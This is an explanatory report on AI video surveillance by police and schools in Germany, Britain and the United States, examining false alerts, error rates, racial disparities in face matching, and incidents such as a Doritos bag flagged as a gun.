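In the first ten months of 2023, officers watching Mannheim's surveillance screens without the software's help spotted 552 incidents that concerned the police. They sent a patrol to 334 of them. They suspected a crime in 185 of those cases and a minor offence in 22. The other 127 involved situations such as drunk or helpless people and medical emergencies.

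The software is not legally allowed to look for most of those 127. Baden-Württemberg's police law allows automatic analysis only at crime hotspots, places with clearly more crime than the rest of the town, and only for behaviour that points to a crime. Someone lying on the ground after a heart attack does not qualify. If the police relied entirely on the black monitor, they could miss over a third of the incidents to which they now send a patrol. In 2025 the ministry was considering changing the law to cover people in need of help.

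Müller told AlgorithmWatch that officers at first switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements (*In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*). Later it mistook hugs for strangling. Müller replied that a hug may be unwanted, so an officer should take a look. Hugs are sometimes unwanted, but saying that an officer should check them is a much weaker claim than saying that the software recognises violence.

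Other errors occur because video flattens depth, which also caused trouble in Paris. In one case, the software reported a punch when a nursery teacher pointed at something and her arm overlapped, in the picture, with the head of a child standing some distance away.

Mannheim's officers distinguish such mistakes from "technically relevant" detections, which they do not count as false alerts. In these, the software recognises a kicking movement that turns out to be harmless, such as someone pushing off on a skateboard. The evaluation committee in Paris called similar cases operational false positives. If the 2027 evaluation does not count technically relevant detections as false alerts, the false alert share it reports will be much lower than the share of harmless alerts officers receive.

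In a 2022–2023 survey, 58% of 5,487 residents said that video surveillance made them feel safer, up from 51% in 2020. But most of the roughly 25,000 people who received the questionnaire did not respond, and Schabacher and Spallinger note that it excluded residents who do not know German. The question also concerned video surveillance in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what residents think of the software.

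### Hamburg's eleven incidents

Hamburg's police tested the software on the Hansaplatz, a square near the main station, in the summer of 2023. They used four of the square's 22 cameras for three months to find out whether software trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere. They did not train it further during the test.

The accounts agree that eleven incidents were relevant to the police but differ on the number of alerts. Schabacher and Spallinger give about 1,140 alerts and state that only one of the eleven incidents was a crime. At the hearing, Knopp spoke of more than 1,000 alerts with no relevance to criminal law, which is consistent with 1,140 in total. Marx gave a total of 1,400. The interior ministry also reported eleven incidents, including a dangerous assault, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*.

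Marx may have misspoken, since Schabacher and Spallinger drew partly on Marx's own website for their total. Or the totals may cover different periods, because Schabacher and Spallinger's chart runs only from 21 July to 17 September. Eleven is 1.0% of 1,140 and 0.8% of 1,400, so on either total about 99% of the alerts were of no use to the police.

In the same test, the software detected eleven of the twelve known incidents, a hit rate of 92%. This figure does not take into account the 1,100 or so other alerts. With only twelve incidents, the true share detected could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. It could be lower still if there were incidents that neither the software nor anyone else reported.

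According to Knopp, Hamburg's police collected these figures but do not consider them particularly valid. Officers sorted each alert as relevant to the police, technically relevant or irrelevant, and Knopp recommended that future tests define these categories properly. Vague definitions make it hard to tell how many alerts were software mistakes and how many were real but harmless kicks.

Hamburg's interior ministry nevertheless considered the benefit of the technology established. The best argument for this view is the small workload. If the 1,140 alerts came in the period the chart covers, the four cameras raised about 19 a day, whereas the officer on duty at the Cannes film festival received one every 30 seconds. Glancing at 19 pictures a day is a small effort for catching a dangerous assault early. With all 22 cameras connected, however, the same rate per camera would produce about 100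 alerts a day.

Nobody counted the people who crossed the square, so the false positive rate is unknown. If 10,000 people crossed it each day, the rate would be about 0.2%, which is good for video software even though 99% of the alerts were useless.

The police began a longer pilot in 2025. In November, the system detected another dangerous assault and officers were able to intervene, according to the OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. A single success is encouraging, but we can't judge its significance without knowing how many other alerts the system raised.

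### Who sets off the alerts

In 2025 Knopp and colleagues interviewed senior police officers and people who live, work or spend time around the Hansaplatz, including social workers. The officers listed harmless behaviour that had raised alerts or suspicion: hugs that looked like choking, children kicking footballs, people with prams, and people lying down. Sitting with dangling legs could apparently also trigger the software. The police did not let the researchers into the control room, so the study does not show how often these errors occur.

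Homeless people are the most exposed. Many spend their days on the Hansaplatz, they are the most likely to lie on the ground there, and they have fewer other places to go. The Paris software similarly mistook motionless homeless people for abandoned objects. The consequences could be worse in Hamburg, because the alert is for a possible assault and may bring a patrol.

Interviewees who did not see themselves as a target of the police mostly favoured the software, as did some who stood to gain in disputes over who uses the square. Others felt permanently watched and under suspicion. Social workers reported that people had started to avoid the square, which made them harder to find and advise. Knopp stressed that the cameras were only one of many police measures there, so the study cannot isolate their effect.

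Knopp also told the committee that there is practically no information on how the software treats disabled or mentally ill people. Someone who walks with crutches or has involuntary arm movements will produce a stick figure very unlike those of the police trainers who acted out the training scenes. The police could test with volunteers whether this leads to more alerts.

### Training on passers-by

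After the first test, Hamburg changed its law to allow the police to train the software on footage from the square. This makes technical sense because the software needs many examples of ordinary hugs and football games to learn to ignore them, and staged fights do not provide those examples.

Marx said that the police now keep recordings for training for several months, which makes the system more intrusive for the people filmed than the ordinary cameras it was supposed to improve on. Marx also doubted whether the new law provides a proper legal basis. Knopp pointed out that anyone who uses the square could now end up in the training material, even if they are only sitting on a wall. One social worker complained that the police were always training something there.

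Hamburg's police and developers present behaviour detection as a "good" kind of surveillance, in contrast to face recognition. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Data Sacrifices and Purification*, Knopp argues that behaviour detection still needs training data, makes systematic errors and requires new laws that encroach on civil liberties. Knopp calls these "data sacrifices".

### What Berlin's police law permits

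Berlin's parliament passed its own reform in December 2025. The police may now use software to analyse behaviour on video at places with high crime and around buildings under police protection. The law rules out three things:

- official measures triggered automatically by the software's analysis
- automated remote biometric identification, such as live face matching
- the use of the footage to test or train software for such identification

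By contrast, Hesse's police law, amended in December 2024, lets software track a person and identify them biometrically once it has detected suspicious movements. Critics of the Mannheim project had warned that cameras installed to analyse people as stick figures would need only a software update to recognise faces. Berlin's ban is a safeguard against this, although a later parliament could repeal it.

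The Berlin law has critics too. Verfassungsblog's *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) calls behaviour analysis at high-crime places a massive intrusion on people's right to control their personal data, and objects that the rules are vague and evidence that it works is lacking. At the hearing, Vasili Franco, a Green member of parliament, asked whether the police might also use the footage for data analysis or to train other AI, which he said the law permits. Oliver Türpe, the police's chief digital officer, expected training to use only alerts that officers had rated, but said the police had not settled the details. Franco asked again later and got no answer.

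### The pilot sites

Berlin's police plan to start at the Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction in Kreuzberg. Iris Spranger, the state's interior minister, also named the Warschauer Brücke, a bridge next to a railway station. Franco doubted that software could make out behaviour in the crowds there, but police president Barbara Slowik Meisel expected unusual behaviour to stand out more clearly when everyone else is moving the same way. That might help to find someone walking against the flow, but it would not help to detect a punch if other people are blocking the camera's view.

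A separate project covers the city hall, the interior ministry's offices and the Jewish Museum. The police had also wanted to test the software at the parliament building, but Spranger dropped the plan after members objected. Nearly 600 officers guard buildings in Berlin, and Slowik Meisel hopes to free some of them by extending the system to embassies. This use is more likely to succeed because entry to a closed area is much easier to define than an assault. Even Franco thought software could detect someone breaking into an embassy.

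Adesso, a German IT company, won the contract for Berlin's high-crime places. Its system may perform better or worse than Fraunhofer's, so Hamburg's results are a reason for caution in Berlin but don't predict how well adesso's system will work.

### A target of one wrong alert in four

Marx told the committee that, according to press reports, Berlin wants no more than 25% of alerts to be wrong (the false alert share). Marx gave a hypothetical example in which 100,000 people a day cross the Alexanderplatz, a large square in the city centre, with between 100 and 1,000 real incidents among them. To meet the target, Marx argued, the false positive rate would have to be lower than anything current research achieves on real footage.

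The table shows this calculation, assuming the software catches every incident and assesses each person once. The last row uses two incidents a day, about as many as Mannheim's officers spotted daily across the whole city in 2023.

| Real incidents a day | False alerts allowed a day | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 33 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.0007% |

Marx's assumptions favoured the police, since even 100 incidents a day would be extraordinary for one square. With a realistic number, the software would be allowed to wrongly flag only about two people every three days. Marx added that people pass several cameras, which gives the software more chances to make a mistake and further lowers the permissible rate of false alarms.

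In Hamburg, the software raised eleven correct alerts and more than 1,100 false ones. To meet the target, it could have raised only three false ones. Better training might cut the number of false alerts considerably, but it would have to remove over 99% of them without making the software miss more fights. Police could also come closer to the target by counting every real kick or shove as a correct alert, whether or not it was a police matter.

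Slowik Meisel told the committee that if 99.9% of alerts were false, the police would have to discuss whether the system was worthwhile. At the time of the hearing, the police intended to evaluate the system themselves, and Spranger left open whether to commission an outside report. The committee adjourned the matter until it had the transcript. Berlin planned to award the building-protection contract in the third quarter of 2026.

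## Live face matching against police watchlists in Britain

Live face matching in London already does far better than Berlin's target of no more than one wrong alert in four. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, a false alert share of 0.5%. Software that looks for fights is far from meeting Berlin's target, and about 99% of the alerts on Hamburg's Hansaplatz were of no use to the police.

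Matching faces is easier than interpreting what people are doing. Its accuracy is also the best measured of any method of scoring people from video, because officers can usually check within minutes whether an alert matched the right person.

British police use of live face matching has grown quickly. The consultancy Leapwise counted 613 deployments by ten forces since 2015, three quarters of them in 2024 and 2025 (cited in Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). The cameras had scanned 13.3 million faces, a figure that counts someone who walked past twice as two faces.

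### From a face to a similarity score

The software finds a face in the video, straightens and crops it, and passes it to a neural network, which converts it into a vector, a list of numbers often called a template. The police have already converted every photograph on the watchlist in the same way. During training, the developers adjusted the network until pictures of the same person gave similar vectors and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones. They didn't choose what each number should stand for, so no single number represents, say, the width of the nose.

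A common way to compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ is to measure the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Manufacturers may rescale the result. POST gives 0.6 as the threshold for an alert, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the Bangkok system, the threshold is not a probability.

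The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so a longer list creates more chances for error. If each comparison with a stranger has a small probability $f$ of passing the threshold, and the list has $N$ faces, then

$$P(\text{false alert}) = 1 - (1 - f)^N \approx N f$$

Doubling the list therefore roughly doubles the false positive rate, even though the software has not changed.

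After an alert, an officer needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's template immediately. The police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

### What a match says about danger

The similarity score measures how closely a person resembles someone on the watchlist. Someone wanted for missing a court date can get a very high score, while a murderer who is not on the list will not trigger an alert. Being on the list does not necessarily mean that someone is dangerous. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*, which covers an audit of two Welsh forces, describes watchlists built from categories of crime, without an assessment of the threat each person poses.

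The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,067 correct alerts, so more than half of those alerts did not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. But counting only arrests understates how many alerts were useful. Police also list people who must obey court conditions, such as some registered sex offenders, and an officer may stop them to check that they are complying. If the person is complying, the alert is still correct, and whether the stop was worthwhile depends on why police listed them.

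The arrests also vary in seriousness. The courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the Met wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. More than a quarter of the arrests involved offences against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. These cases strongly support the police's argument, but they are not typical of the people the cameras pick out.

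### The National Physical Laboratory's test of live matching

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, test their face-matching software, according to the Met's website. NPL published the results in 2023. Volunteers of known age, sex and ethnicity walked past police cameras among the public, and NPL put their photographs on a test watchlist so that it could count misses.

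At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. The false positive rate was about 1 in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both rates work out to about one false match per 60 million comparisons between a stranger's face and a face on the watchlist.

If the miss rate was also 11% in the Met's operations, which produced 2,067 correct alerts, the system would have missed about 250 other people on the watchlists. The real number could be higher because people on the run have reasons to look down or cover their faces.

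The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups or between men and women at a match threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, such as 0.56, Black people were significantly more likely to be wrongly matched. At 0.64 there were no false positives. Age mainly affected missed matches, as the software was less likely to recognise people under 20.

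Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, as saying that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", though it still needs safeguards and oversight. NPL's results support a weaker claim, because the same software produced a significant gap at one setting and no detectable gap at another. Its fairness therefore depends partly on a threshold that police can change.

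The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the rates were equal. NPL had only a handful of false matches to compare at 0.6, and a setting with no false matches provides none. If one of two equally sized groups really had twice the false positive rate of the other, a test would need about 70 false matches to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, this would take about 420,000 passes by the cameras.

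The results also apply only to the software that NPL tested. Essex Police, which used a different supplier, paused live matching over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a blog post by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

### How a tiny error rate can hide a large gap

The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in 2024–25 and had ten false alerts, a false positive rate of about 1 in 310,000. Eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged were Black.

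An overall rate $r$ is an average of each group's rate, weighted by the group's share of the crowd. If $p$ is the share of passers-by who are Black, then

$$r = p\,r_{\text{Black}} + (1 - p)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

A group that makes up a small part of the crowd can therefore have a much higher rate without raising the average much. The Met does not record the ethnicity of everyone who walks past, so the group's share of the crowd, $p$, is unknown. Black people are about 13.5% of London's population, but their share could be much larger where the police set up their cameras.

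| Assumed Black share of passers-by | False positive rate, Black people | False positive rate, everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 26 |
| 25% | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 12 |
| 40% | 1 in 155,000 | 1 in 930,000 | 6 |

All three rows are consistent with the same overall rate of 1 in 310,000.

The Met says the numbers are too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the gap. But if everyone faced the same risk, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about 1% of the time, even if 40% of passers-by were Black. If the share were 13.5%, as in London's population, the probability would be about four in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless the crowds were very different from London's population.

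Black people can be falsely matched more often than others even if the software's error rate per comparison is the same for everyone. False matches are most likely between people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, so a watchlist with many young Black men gives a young Black man walking past more people to be mistaken for. To separate this effect from bias in the software, researchers would need to know the demographic make-up of each watchlist and of the crowd.

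Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who has tracked the deployments for years, wants to pause the expansion of live facial recognition in London. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) summarises her objections, including a disproportionate effect on Black and brown communities and a lack of transparency. Garbett writes in the foreword to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that she is not opposed to technology and that some advances save lives.

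### One trial, several error rates

Disputes about the accuracy of live matching are often about which denominator to use. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's test deployments in 2018 and 2019. The software raised 42 alerts, and they could confirm only eight (19%) as correct, which implied a false alert share of up to 81%. The Met preferred to divide errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. This was roughly a false positive rate.

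In that trial, staff checked the 42 alerts and rejected 16 as not credible. Officers pursued the other 26, lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Even after the staff check, 14 of the 22 people stopped were the wrong person.

The technology has improved greatly since then. The table compares the Met's figures for 2024–25 with two later trials.

| | Met, 2024–25 | Croydon pilot | British Transport Police |
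|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3.1 million | over 470,000 | over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests | 962 | 173 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,200 | 2,700 | no arrests |

In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture for six months and monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that one arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. There was one false alert, which would be less than 0.6% of all alerts if each arrest followed a separate correct alert. The Met now plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho.

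That count comes from a press release, and the Met did not publish the full evaluation with it, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Met told Statewatch that its next annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the project. One false alert is also too few to calculate a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly be five times higher, around 1 in 85,000, which would still be low.

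Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the British Transport Police, who police the railways, spent £320,000 on their London trial and made no arrests directly from face matching. The trial did as well as Croydon's on false positive rate. But if its one false match was the only alert, all its alerts were false.

At the Croydon rate, the same number of faces would have produced about 180 arrests, so chance cannot explain the lack of arrests. The railway police may have used a narrower watchlist, or the software may have missed more of the people on it. A low false positive rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a system that never issued an alert would also have no false alerts.

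Small deployments can be misleading in the same way. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official record from the port of Holyhead in Wales, lists a three-day operation with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942 faces. The camera captured 2,038 faces and the system raised no alerts, so the published incorrect alert rate was zero. With so few faces, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 700. At that rate, the Met's annual volume would produce more than 4,000 false alerts.

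The Met counted ten false alerts from scanning 3.1 million faces, but NPL's rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced about 500. A higher threshold would explain much of the difference, and newer software may have helped. The count also depends on how officers classify an alert when they lose the person in the crowd or decide not to stop them, because nobody then checks the person's identity.

Supporters can fairly say that a 1 in 310,000 risk is very small compared with the benefit of finding hundreds of wanted people. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that policing will fail unless the police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). POST cites Home Office research in which 64% of the public supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed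 it. Big Brother Watch's main objection is that the police scan over three million faces a year in London to find a few thousand people, which it would still object to if the software made no mistakes.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson with someone on the watchlist. Thompson, who is Black, was on his way home from volunteering with a group that tries to stop young people from carrying knives. Officers stopped him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest. He showed them identification, including a picture of his passport, and they let him go after more than twenty minutes.

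The officers eventually corrected their mistake, but Thompson had to prove who he was. People in Britain do not have to carry identity documents, so someone without a passport photo on their phone could have had a harder time. A false alert about a suitcase in a Paris station takes up a few seconds of an operator's time, while a false match can keep a passer-by in the street for half an hour with police officers who believe he is wanted.

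The officers also had more reason to doubt Thompson's account than they would in an ordinary encounter, because the software had already matched him with someone else. At the Met's 2024–25 rate, an officer could handle 200 alerts before a false one, and might then find it hard to believe a person who says the match is wrong.

At the Met's average rate, a commuter who passed a fixed camera twice a day for 230 working days would have about a 1 in 670 chance of a false alert in a year. The risk is higher for someone who closely resembles a person on a watchlist, because they could trigger alerts on many of those journeys for as long as the police keep putting the listed person on their watchlists.

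Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost. The force announced the result in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

### Searches after the event

British police also use face recognition after a crime, to compare a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with photographs taken when people were arrested. This retrospective search runs on the Police National Database and uses a different algorithm from live matching. A trained operator looks at the faces it returns and passes any confirmed match to an investigator. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners stressed that NPL's findings about this algorithm do not concern other systems (APCC, 2025).

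NPL published those findings in December 2025. At one of the lower settings it tested, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people combines 0.4% for Black men with 9.9% for Black women. At these rates, 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would return a wrong face about 99 times, compared with less than once for the same number of searches for white people who were not in it.

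In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* states that police training and procedures protect the public from this bias.

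Alvi Choudhury's arrest gives reason to doubt this. Thames Valley Police arrested him after a retrospective search flagged him as a possible suspect. They later acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force still concluded that the arrest was not racial profiling, because officers had assessed the images themselves. If so, those officers failed to catch the software's mistake.

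The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, to investigate, and the National Police Chiefs' Council supported the inspection. HMICFRS reported its findings in November 2026. They cover 291,341 searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. This is roughly a year's worth, since Liberty Investigates reports more than 25,000 searches a month.

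CaraComp concludes that a match is a lead, not proof. It recommends that police look for other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, get a second trained person to agree, and write down what they checked. A second opinion is worth little if the second person already knows the first one's answer, and an inspector could find that out only from a written record. CaraComp has a commercial interest in careful comparison, but its advice would apply equally to a live match.

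### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO has been auditing how forces handle the data, starting with South Wales Police and Gwent Police, which use both live matching and retrospective searches (ICO, 2025). Computer Weekly reports that the regulator was "encouraged" by what it found and had agreed the audit's scope with the two forces. The audits cover governance, such as training, oversight and record-keeping, and do not test the algorithms in detail. A good result therefore means that a force has sound procedures, but is little evidence of how often its software is wrong.

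By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that compliance was better for live matching than for retrospective searches. Live matching takes place in public, with signs and published results. Retrospective searches happen in an office, and the person may never learn of them; Choudhury found out only after he had complained.

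The ICO supports responsible police use of the technology. In its research, 53% of people named accuracy among the most important factors in regulating it, compared with 35% for officer training and 33% for safeguards against bias. No single figure would address all three concerns, since a force can have a very low overall error rate while most of its errors fall on one group. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out plans for an independent watchdog, which the government announced in November 2026.

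## Gun alarms from school cameras in the United States, and the human check

Police sent to a gun alert have to assume that the gun may be real, so companies that sell gun detection software to American schools have human reviewers check alerts before passing them to the police. In Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, reviewers correctly dismissed an alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed teenagers who had been eating crisps.

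### From camera to police call

Gun detection software searches video from a school's existing cameras for people visibly holding something that looks like a firearm. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes how Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert, works. The software scores each suspicious object, and the company's monitoring staff look at those that pass a threshold. If they see a possible gun, they send the school district an alert with video and enlarged images that highlight the object. School officials then decide whether to involve the police.

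Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and that an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. When Baltimore County bought the product, Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported that it could lock doors and notify police automatically. The county chose a slower procedure, in which safety staff at the school district's central office validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

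### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. The district and the students' later lawsuit give this sequence:

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| before 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | looked at an image that the software had scored at 90% and forwarded it |
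| 7:04 | Omnilert's system | sent the alert to district staff and police |
| 7:05–7:06 | two district safety officials and a police liaison officer | looked at the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | the principal | reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | the first patrol officer | arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

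The police had their guns drawn when they reached the students. Early news reports described officers handcuffing and searching Allen. The lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, and that at least six police cars came. The police found no weapon.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. The office found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came in a separate text, which a person studying an image on a phone could easily overlook. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

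People therefore learned from the cancellation that the alert was wrong, but the alert was not withdrawn. By the time the patrol officer set out, the message had also changed to a report of a person with a weapon, though three people had dismissed the object the software flagged.

### Explanations and inquiries

Omnilert blamed the alert on the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand, with something extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. Allen disagreed with the company's explanation when police showed him the picture.

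Omnilert and the district both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. That is fair for the district's reviewers, who recognised the error in two minutes, but harder to accept for Omnilert's monitoring staff, who had looked at the same object and passed the alert on.

The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it detects objects and does not use race as a factor. That conclusion is based on the software's design, not on a measurement of its errors. Poor lighting, for example, could affect pictures of dark-skinned people's hands more than others, and a tester would have to compare false alerts between groups to check. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a question about the principal's decision that a finding about the software cannot answer.

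The district told investigators that it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance records. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with the company's app so that everyone sees the same thing, and training senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025. Its three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert runs until 2027.

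Four current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has ruled on the claims. The complaint quotes an officer telling the students "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Omnilert said it was "truly sorry" for the fear the students had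 experienced. The district still stands by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

### What "99% false" means

The inspector general found that between November 2023 and November 2025, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. The complaint states that more than 99% of the district's Omnilert alerts were false positives, but that figure is the share of alerts that did not need the police. Matthews points out that some of those alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the share of false alerts could be lower.

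Of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, the company's staff discarded about 9,600 and forwarded 400 to the district, and fewer than four needed the police. The district received "thousands" of alerts. If that means between 2,000 and 10,000, the software flagged between 50,000 and 250,000 objects in two years, or only about three to 13 a year for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted. Still, nearly all the alerts were of no use to the police, as in Hamburg.

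These figures are also a reason to doubt the 90% score, which a principal would probably read as a nine-in-ten chance that a student had a gun. If such scores were common and accurate, far more than 1% of the alerts would have needed police, unless most of the alerts were for guns carried by officers.

### The gun that the cameras missed in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded others and then killed himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's software, and the district's spokesman said the next day that the system had failed to detect the pistol, as Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reported.

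The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert holds the district responsible in its account, printed in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The company says the district had connected the software to about a quarter of the school's cameras, including just one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. It believes the gun stayed hidden until the shooting began. It also says the same camera later raised an alert for police officers' drawn guns, which it considers proof that the system worked.

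The later alerts show that the software was running, but not that it would have detected a pistol soon enough to help. An officer with a drawn gun in an emptying room is probably easier to detect than a student with a pistol in a lunchtime crowd. Police testing similar software in Cannes found that it missed some of the guns officers wore close to their bodies. Even so, Omnilert's defence of its software is reasonable, since no software can detect a gun that is out of the camera's view. But the students' safety depends on the miss rate of the whole installation, including the unconnected cameras.

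In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. His complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. The district has since connected more cameras and added scanners from another company, Evolv, at its middle and high schools.

The value of gun detection in schools depends on how often attackers show a weapon early, which the Antioch gunman apparently did not do. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told CNN that detection has "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting because attackers usually hide their weapon until just before they use it, but that claim is too strong. The Nashville district's spokesman pointed to the 2023 attack on the city's Covenant School, where the attacker came from outside with a gun in view, and software might have gained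 time there.

### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The boy wore camouflage and held a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report quoted in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers told the officer only afterwards that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument, according to Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*.

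ZeroEyes hires reviewers with military or police experience because they know what guns look like. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the company's co-founder defended the reviewers' decision about a student with a clarinet, saying that the student strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". The reviewers may well have been right about the resemblance, but experience with guns doesn't help much in recognising a clarinet. A music teacher at the school might have recognised it immediately.

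Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania disabled an AI weapons detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The detector senses objects through Wi-Fi signals, so its errors are weak evidence of how camera systems perform.

### Missing accuracy data

The companies advertise speed and reliability more than error rates. In a statement quoted in the Baltimore complaint, Omnilert claims that its software can tell guns from phones and hand tools, but readers can't judge that claim without a false positive rate. ZeroEyes gave a live demonstration at a Florida high school in 2021. A demonstration can show that software detects a gun held up to a camera, but not how often it misses one in a crowded corridor.

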